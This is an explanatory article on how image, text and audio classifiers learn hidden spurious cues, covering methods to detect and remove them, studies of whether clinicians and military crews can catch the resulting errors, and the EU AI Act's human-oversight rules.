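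All four models gave higher scores to diseases that the edit had not added. ElixrB, a foundation model for chest X-rays, had some of the largest errors. Its scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The scores of Ark+, another foundation model, changed least, but an added lung mass still raised all its other scores by 20 to 58 points.

These figures depend on the quality of the edits. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no unedited images for comparison. They also found an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images meant to show something else, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was often correct. That can't explain a higher score for a hernia, but Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may also make changes too subtle for a reader to see, and a model could respond to those.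 An X-ray put through the generator with no disease added would have helped to measure this effect, but the six edited versions didn't include one.

Other tests look for a suspected cue in a model's embeddings instead of its answers. Cajas and colleagues compared 13 such detectors, all of which require the user to name the attribute, such as sex or age, in advance. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of them raised an alarm every time. Four others never raised one, however strong the planted shortcut was, because they depend on information that the artificial data lacked. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors in this test to agree eliminated false alarms, but since three always raise an alarm, this amounts to requiring at least four of the other nine. On seven models for reading chest X-rays, between six and eight of the 13 detectors flagged the patient's sex. Without the three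 unreliable detectors, the count was three to five of ten. Because these tests examine embeddings and not answers, even a correct alarm wouldn't show that a diagnosis depends on the patient's sex.

### Saliency maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag with saliency maps made by a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's score and divides it up backwards through the network. If unit i contributes z_ij to unit j in the next layer, and unit j has relevance R_j, then

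R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit below it and 1 from another. Its relevance is divided in proportion, so those two units get 6 and 2. Repeating this down to the input gives every pixel a number, and the numbers add up to the original score. A bright patch on the map shows where this rule assigned a large share of the score, but it doesn't establish what would happen if the patch changed.

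Adebayo and colleagues tested four other kinds of saliency map on models whose reliance they already knew. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the images of one category, then compared each saliency map with an ideal one that marked only the planted cue. On their similarity scale, unrelated images score close to 0, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate and scores above 0.75 are high.

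| Pictures containing the tag | Maps for a model that relies on the tag | Maps for a model that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

For the dogs, the maps marked the tag about as clearly for the model that did not rely on it as for the model that did. An engineer who suspected the tag would probably have concluded that both models relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the maps revealed it reliably.

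An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On those pictures, three of the four methods produced maps for the reliant model that were only weakly similar to those for the clean model (0.32 to 0.42), but an engineer normally has only one model and no clean version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

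Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user specifies. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but only when the researchers tested for those cues by name. Even then, it detected the blur poorly. In a trial with 200 people, participants who were not warned about possible cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw.

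### Grouping the explanations

One saliency map explains one answer, and the revealing picture may be one that nobody opens. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which makes a saliency map for every picture in a category and groups similar maps. The similarity between maps h_i and h_j can be

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge; σ sets how quickly. A person then looks at some pictures from each group to work out what the model was using.

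For the PASCAL horses, this produced four groups: horses with riders, source tags in upright pictures, source tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The aeroplanes are better evidence for the method, because nobody had planted or suspected the cue it found. The neural network used the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had not noticed when they inspected saliency maps for all 20 categories by hand. SpRAy put those pictures in a group of their own, and changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's answers.

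SpRAy did much worse in Delzer and Bender (2026), *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, with as few as ten examples of each exception to the planted correlation. SpRAy separated the groups almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness in simple artificial images, but when the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 20% of the images in one of its groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender got usable groups for five of nine datasets, and nearly always had to draw the boundaries by eye because automatic grouping failed. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same results.

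In two of the failures, SpRAy may have found real spurious correlations that the researchers had introduced by accident when choosing their images, rather than the cue they had planted. It grouped pictures of human tissue by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, and it often grouped photographs of blond and dark-haired people by background colour. Finding accidental correlations would be harder and more useful than finding planted ones, but the researchers did not follow this up.

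### Descriptions in words

Language models can suggest cues that a developer hasn't considered. In *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data determine which patterns predict a label. Language models then rewrite texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls.

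They applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The rewriting experiment confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a model of similar design, on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not by itself show that a model uses it.

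Most of the confirmed patterns, such as shared words and negation, were already well known to researchers. The training text of the language model that proposed them may well have described them, so this is weak evidence that the model can find new ones. A second test, on classifiers of abusive comments, gives somewhat better evidence. Human annotators had marked mentions of eight groups of people in these data. Without access to those annotations, the search found mentions of six of the groups but missed mentions of men and women. It also found patterns that the annotators had not marked, such as frequent use of "you". The search can't find cues that a short program can't express, such as topic or writing style.

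*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) tried a similar approach with sound. The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. To find out what a classifier used, they silenced short stretches of a recording and noted which ones affected its answer. Six audio models described the most important stretches, and a language model looked for recurring descriptions. The researchers kept a description if at least three of the six supported it.

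They also tested each classifier on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. Recall here is the share of recordings the classifier gets right, averaged over the target sound and all other sounds.

| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound in training | Recall with it | Recall without it | Relevant description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
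| Car | Man speaking | 90% | 77% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Woman speaking | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the descriptions clearly identified it for three of them. For the fourth, the bird classifier, someone would have to listen to the recordings to discover that "Continuous Sound" meant wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no description mentioned one. The audio models also made mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion, so a description needs checking before anyone treats it as a cue.

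### Features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders search a network's internal activations, which are the numbers that its layers pass on, for features that a person might be able to name. An autoencoder is a small additional network. It converts a list of activations a into a longer list h, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original list as â. Training usually makes

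‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |h_k|

small. The first part measures the error in the reconstruction, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Researchers examine which inputs activate each feature, give it a name, and strengthen or suppress it to see what changes.

This is attractive for finding unknown cues because nobody has to specify a concept beforehand. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite one practical success, the Sieve project. Its researchers adjusted features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and improved a language model's results on coding problems where these mattered. But Lee and colleagues consider such features too unreliable for routine repairs. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case they cite, a feature linked to refusing requests in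 chats did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

They also describe a problem that better autoencoders may not solve. If every doctor in the training data were a man and every man a doctor, a unit that responds to doctors and a unit that responds to men would behave identically, so a researcher could give either one the wrong name. Similarly, if every tank in a collection stands on gravel, activations from those pictures can't establish whether a feature represents the tank or the gravel. Telling them apart requires a picture of a tank somewhere else, which an ordinary behavioural test would also need.

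### Cues that have no picture or name

People receive all of these explanations as pictures or phrases, and some cues don't fit into either. JPEG compression, for example, leaves traces across the whole image. If a network responded to them, even a perfectly accurate saliency map would mark the entire image, and a person looking at a photo of a dog would still see only the dog. A feature inside the network that responds to compression would activate on images that seem to have nothing in common. Cues to race in X-rays are hard to show for the same reason.

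One reply is that a developer can detect reliance on a cue without naming it. The bird classifier's recall fell by 18 percentage points without the wind, and that measurement doesn't depend on having a word for wind. Engineers can resave every photograph at the same compression setting and check whether accuracy changes, even if they can't see any difference in the images. Hiding the vehicle in a radar image tests for reliance in the same way.

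This reply is correct, but the experimenter still needs some idea of where the cue is or what would change it, even without knowing what it looks like. Bolaños and colleagues, for example, knew to leave out the recordings with wind. Hiding everything outside the vehicle would not reveal reliance on the vehicle's own brightness. The control that needs the least prior knowledge is to collect data from many places, devices and dates, and to report accuracy separately for each. This can expose a cue that nobody has imagined, as long as its link to the label differs somewhere in the collection.

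### Removing a known cue

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the example with 1,000 photographs of tanks and trucks, this means keeping 25 of each combination of vehicle and ground and discarding the other 900.

Adding images is less wasteful. Cooke and colleagues trained a model on real X-rays together with edited ones. Its AUC rose by 3% to 19% on new images from two collections, one that had supplied the real X-rays and one that had supplied the generator's training images. On X-rays from outside collections, it rose by 1% to 11% for five of the six diseases. But each edited image had gained only one disease, which introduced a slight spurious correlation, and the model tended to score a disease too low when another was present.

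In group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues kept all the data but minimised the worst-group risk instead of the average risk. Each training step updates the model on every group, but gives more weight to groups on which the model's error has been high. Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's risk, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant, because small groups usually lose more accuracy on new data. With C = 1, this would add 0.2 for the 25 tanks on grass and about 0.05 for the 475 tanks on gravel.

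This fails once a large network has memorised its training pictures, as does giving rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues prevented that by strongly penalising large network weights or by stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy on new data | Ordinary training | Group DRO, trained to the end | Group DRO, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds on land or water | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
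| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The method modestly lowered average accuracy, for example from 97.3% to 93.2% for the birds. It also requires someone to record the group of every training example. A label such as "scanner A" is enough, even if nobody knows what cue distinguishes that scanner's images from the rest.

Retraining only the last layer needs fewer such records. It rests on the assumption that a network which relies on gravel has usually learned to extract the shape of the vehicle as well, but gives it too little weight in the final step. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure, called deep feature reweighting, roughly as follows:

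1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take a set of labelled examples, preferably ones that the network did not see in step 1, and record for each whether the cue is present.
3. Sort them into groups, one for each combination of label and cue.
4. Discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.
5. Freeze every layer of the network except the last.
6. Train the last layer on the balanced set for a few passes.

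Ravuru and Srivastava combined this with their automatic search, forming the groups from the patterns it found. On the abusive comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% published for hand-labelled groups. On pairs of sentences, however, retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 3.4 percentage points, with no compensating benefit. A different method worked best there, so success on one task is a poor guide to which remedy to use on another.

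### When exceptions are rare

Delzer and Bender tested the remedies with far fewer exceptions than Sagawa and colleagues had. Exceptions might be this scarce in images of a rare disease or an enemy's vehicles. In the most extreme datasets, the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, and each kind of exception had eight images for training and two for validation, the step in which the researchers chose between versions of a model.

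Two methods use explanations of the network. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious cue, then trains the network further with a penalty if its output is sensitive to changes in that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label.

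| Task and cue | No remedy | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a small square; brightness of the background | 2% | 5% | 50% | 54% | 88% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 7% | 34% | 5% | 33% | 51% |
| Blond hair; sex | 38% | 36% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Cancer in tissue; colouring typical of one hospital | 9% | 23% | 54% | 69% | 46% |
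| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 48% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies on new images, with the researchers supplying true group labels to the methods that need them. The follicle data are a real medical collection with a natural correlation and many more exceptions to it (93 training images in the smallest group), which probably explains why retraining the last layer did so well there. In the other rows, retraining had only 32 images to use, and the network had usually memorised them already, so there was almost nothing to correct.

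This comparison puts last-layer retraining and group DRO at a disadvantage because it does not use them as their inventors intended. To give every method the same starting point and data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images already used in training, although that method's inventors recommend fresh ones, and applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD, which performed best on most datasets.

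Developers can use CFKD without knowing what the cue is. It can work when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation, whereas group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples of every combination of category and cue, and RR-ClArC needs at least one category that includes pictures both with and without the cue. However, CFKD needs a teacher that can judge thousands of altered pictures correctly. In these experiments, the researchers used a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with the original problem would not have.

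A human teacher might still help with a cue that people can't perceive. An expert can reject an altered picture by recognising that it still shows a truck, without noticing what the generator changed. The approach is less promising if the expert can't reliably judge the label either. In another version of the tissue data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender, who aren't pathologists, couldn't tell from the altered images what had gone wrong.

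Results generally got worse when the true groups were replaced with those from SpRAy. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC's accuracy averaged over the groups was 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the network with no remedy. A wrong guess about the cue can therefore do harm. Another reason these methods are hard to repair may be that a network doesn't store a cue in one place. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that spurious features are only partly separate from others inside a network, and that how separate they are depends on the network's design.

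Even when the true groups are known, two validation images are too few to show whether a remedy has worked. A network that gets a rare group right half the time has a one in four chance of classifying both images correctly. If a developer tries 20 equally poor settings with independent results, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Delzer and Bender found that settings that looked best in validation sometimes did badly on the large test set. A developer with few exceptions usually has no large test set to reveal the mistake.

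### What a buyer or commander can conclude from a clean result

Suppose a company reports that it checked its tank detector for shortcuts and found none. If the testers changed a particular cue directly, the result is good evidence about that cue. For example, if they swap the ground in 300 randomly chosen images and no answer changes, a buyer can be 95% confident that swapping it would change no more than about 1% of answers. (For n images without a change, the limit is roughly 3/n.) This conclusion covers only images and kinds of ground like those in the test, so it doesn't cover snow if none of the replacements showed any.

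A search for unknown cues is harder to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the detector relies on a cue that will fail in use, and h the chance that the search would find such a cue. If the search finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, the probability becomes

p(1 − h) / (1 − ph)

If p is 50%, a search that finds three-quarters of such cues would reduce the probability to 20%, while one that finds a tenth of them would reduce it only to 47%. The audio experiment's result was three out of four, but its cues were sounds that people can hear and name. For a cue like the blurred background, h could be close to zero.

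The company can estimate h by planting cues in copies of its training data, including some that people can't see, and asking a team that doesn't know about the cues to run the search. Without such a test, a search that finds nothing is ambiguous. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched one set of answers written by language models, none of 95 candidate patterns passed their statistical tests. They could not tell whether the data contained no surface cues or only cues that their short programs couldn't express.

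## Whether a human overseer can catch the error

A search for hidden cues can miss some, so many organisations rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. They use the model as a decision-support system, which makes recommendations while a doctor, officer or official formally decides. To catch an error caused by a hidden cue, this person needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, a reason to doubt this particular output, time to investigate it, and the authority to reject it.

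When a model relies on a cue that people can't see, the cue gives an overseer no reason to doubt the answer. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy because of a faint trace that one scanner leaves in its images. The radiologist can't see the trace, and the answer looks like any of the model's correct answers. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that human oversight is "of limited use" when a model relies on race in X-rays. But a radiologist can notice that a model is wrong without knowing why. A cloudy patch on the X-ray and a fever may be enough to reject the answer.

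Factors unrelated to the cue often affect the person's time or authority. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military use, that people under time pressure struggle to verify these systems' recommendations independently, and that repeated deference may erode the skill needed to do so. Formal authority may not be enough either. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews with 22 health professionals, 17 of whom worried about AI being wrong but confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it".

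People also tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A model that relies on a shortcut is consistently accurate until conditions change, so its users have probably learned to trust it by the time it fails.

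### Clinicians advised by a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could avoid being misled by a model with a known fault. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

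Two of the cases came without a model's prediction, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map for each prediction. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

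| Change in clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or helped moderately. Some maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80 and irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician had to work out that the model was responding to age to benefit from these maps.

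This test was easier than one with an imperceptible cue, because the clinicians had plenty of other evidence and the maps highlighted something a doctor could name. But they were judging written cases with an unfamiliar model, and clinicians who use a model for months might learn its faults.

The averages also suggest how a biased model could pass a trial. If the bias affects a share b of patients, and the figures for predictions without maps apply, the model raises overall accuracy as long as

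2.9(1 − b) > 11.3b

which is true if b is below about 20%. A hospital that measured only the average would see an improvement, even though its clinicians had become much worse at diagnosing the affected patients.

Wrong advice has misled experts in other medical studies too. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites examples from mammography, lung nodules and chest X-rays. It is less clear whether explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth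 strep throat screening*, but all the advice in that study was correct. In such a test, an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will look helpful, even if it does not help them reject bad advice.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Military crews have wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected automated identifications. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems killed three people, partly because of faulty automated identification and a habit of using the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

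Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

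The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice in general. The average participant had also got only 2.65 of 5 practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5, and so had good reason to take advice.

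Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. So people who can check an answer often resist bad advice, even when they have only seconds to look.

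The result doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, and they scored 77% on the five practice pictures, compared with 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove this difference in skill, because five pictures are a rough measure of it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust of AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

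The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it offers no protection if the tests contained the same hidden cue as the training data. In that case, an accurate description of the testing would increase a careful officer's trust in a model that relies on the cue.

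### How much a second judgement adds

Suppose a model and a person each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and their errors are independent. The chance that both are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Now suppose the person simply defers to the model in 70% of cases and judges the rest independently. Both are wrong whenever the model errs and the person either defers or makes the same mistake:

0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 7.3%

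In 1,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors. A person who always judged independently would disagree with 90 of them, while one who deferred this often would disagree with only 27. (The 70% is an illustration, and the aircraft experiments found much lower rates.)

The calculation assumes that the person defers to the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. This is realistic for an imperceptible cue, because nothing in the output signals an error. If errors came with warning signs and the person deferred on only 20% of the wrong answers, the joint error would fall to 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 2.8%.

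It also assumes that the person's errors are uncorrelated with the model's. If their errors have correlation φ and the person never defers to the model, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Correlation between errors | Person always judges independently of the model's answer | Person defers in 70% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

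A human overseer can sometimes catch an error that a model makes because it relies on a hidden cue. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (2026) that models make different errors from people because they work differently. A tank detector that relies on gravel will fail on grass, where an analyst may still recognise the tank easily. The model and the overseer are more likely to make the same error when both depend on the same poor information, such as a blurred image or an outdated map, or when the people who labelled the training data made the same mistakes as the overseer.

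Even without a shared blind spot, the final decisions would have a 1% error rate only if somebody correctly resolved every disagreement between the model and the person. They would disagree in 18% of cases. If the person's answer always prevailed, 10% of the decisions would be wrong, the same as without the model.

### When the person has different evidence

An overseer is most likely to catch the error when they use evidence that the hidden cue can't affect. A doctor can examine the patient and order a blood test. An analyst can compare a radar detection with an infrared image or a report from someone on the ground. Both can catch the error without knowing that the model used a hidden cue.

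The overseer's other source of evidence must not share the spurious cue that misled the model. A second X-ray from the same scanner will contain the same trace, and another model trained on the same photographs may also rely on gravel. The overseer also has to use the evidence. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had symptoms and laboratory results, but the biased model still lowered their accuracy. Recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer is a sensible precaution. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and it may have helped them resist wrong advice, although the experiments didn't test a different order.

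Errors are harder to catch when the model is usually more accurate than the person overseeing it, which is often why an organisation bought the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 20%, independently. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 212 times, and the model will be right in 196 of those. A person who defers to the model when they disagree is therefore being reasonable, not showing automation bias. The organisation would have to investigate all 212 disagreements to catch 16 of the model's 20 errors.

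Suppose the model moves to a new hospital where its cue no longer works, and its error rate rises to 40%. The person is now right in 73% of disagreements. No single case reveals the change, but the number of disagreements rises from 212 to 440 per 1,000 cases. A hospital could notice this increase within weeks if its doctors recorded their own judgements before seeing the model's answer. If they saw the answer first and mostly agreed with it, the hospital would lose this warning.

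Checking only the patients the model flags would also miss those it wrongly classifies as healthy. An organisation that can't afford a second source of evidence for every patient can still get one for a random sample of those the model classifies as healthy.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in medicine, infrastructure and recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop it.

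These rules do much more to give overseers authority than to give them evidence. Knowing that people trust machines too much doesn't help an overseer tell which outputs to doubt. The duty to enable correct interpretation may also be hard to meet because, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, people often can't find out why a system made a decision. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and has no general requirement for independent evidence. It comes closest to requiring such evidence for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border control, and it doesn't require the two people to use different sources.

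*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also weakened a related duty. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 14 will not apply to an army's tank detector, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military,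 defence or national security purposes.

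## The argument against relying on such models in military and safety-critical decisions

The EU's rules on human oversight do not bind armies, but the law of war does, and a commander who attacks the wrong building cannot take the attack back. The case against relying on models with hidden cues in such decisions has four premises:

1. These models may rely on cues that nobody has identified.
2. Tests cannot show that the cues will hold in a war or an emergency, where conditions are new and opponents adapt.
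3. The people who oversee the models often cannot catch the failure.
4. The decisions are irreversible, and in war they carry legal duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions.

According to this argument, such models should not have decisive weight in these decisions without further assurance. A model has decisive weight if its output can lead to an attack, or to a patient being sent home, when the rest of the evidence would not justify it. The argument therefore does not rule out a model that only suggests where an analyst should look next.

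Hidden cues don't have to fail often for the argument to work. Suppose a commander wants to be at least 95% sure that a target is military. A detector's reports are right 98% of the time while its cue holds, and 50% of the time once the cue has failed. If q is the chance that the cue has failed in this particular place, then

P(target is military) = 0.98(1 − q) + 0.5q

This drops below 95% as soon as q exceeds about 6%. To send a drone for another photograph, being 80% sure might be plenty, and q could then be as high as 37%. (The law of war sets no such percentages. They only illustrate why the same model can be good enough for one decision and not for another.)

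### Human judgement is opaque too

People also rely on cues they can't identify. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that humans cannot fully explain their own judgements, and that armies have long worked with dogs, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Ordinary software fails as well. In 1991, a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran.

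*Off Target* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions the Patriot failure but argues that neural networks pose a different problem, because engineers cannot trace their rules as they can with conventional software. It gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the far right end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the far right. Greater skill would only have taken the agent to the wrong place faster. CNAS warns that a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things could likewise get better at finding them.

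A model's errors can all come at once. This is a better reason to treat models and people differently than opacity, which is a poor reason on its own. If analysts wrongly approve 2% of targets, independently of one another, they will make about 20 mistakes in a campaign of 1,000 targets and rarely more than 30. A model could average the same number by making no mistakes in 19 such campaigns out of 20 and 400 in the other, where conditions cause the cue it relies on to fail.

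Analysts' errors aren't fully independent either, because analysts have similar training and use the same databases. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). He thinks AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies what militaries already do.

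Models and people should therefore be compared on error rates measured in conditions like those of the decision. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, which shows why a single average isn't enough. These figures are too old to describe the current system, and a fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in bad weather.

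### A pattern that people cannot see may be real

An unidentified cue may also be a good one. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the most valuable advice from advanced AI will often be advice that commanders can't understand. Their best example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first dismissed the move as a mistake, but it proved pivotal. A commander who rejects such advice because it looks wrong may lose to an enemy who accepts it.

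This would be a good reply to a proposal to ban all imperceptible cues, but the first premise requires only that nobody knows what the cue is, and therefore whether it is sound. AlphaGo's patterns had passed an unusually severe test, because the rules of Go never change and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the result of each one. An army cannot test a model's patterns in millions of real wars, and the results of simulated wars depend on their designers' assumptions.

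Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed models analyse the same problem, so that commanders don't have to trust a single one. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the models agreed; otherwise, a person would investigate. Hill and Blair compare this to artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independently calculated firing solutions match.

The artillery comparison also suggests how the method could fail. If both calculations start from the same wrong map reference, they will match and the shells will land in the wrong place. Similarly, two radar networks with very different pretraining both learned to identify hidden vehicles from the surrounding ground, because both had trained on the same images. Hill and Blair suggest using models with different algorithms or training data, but different data are much more likely than different algorithms to expose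 a spurious correlation. Disagreement between models is a useful warning in either case, but agreement is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to rely on the same cue.

### What tests can establish

Wood argues that soldiers need to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but don't need to know why it does it. This is clearly right for many existing weapons, such as missiles that home in on radio signals typical of enemy radar and ship guns that respond to the speed and heading of an incoming object. Most of these weapons don't use AI, so they have no learned cues that could fail. Wood also considers opacity acceptable in a program that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight, where hitting the wrong target is much less likely. The second premise matters little in such cases, because the conditions of use are narrow and the testers know them.

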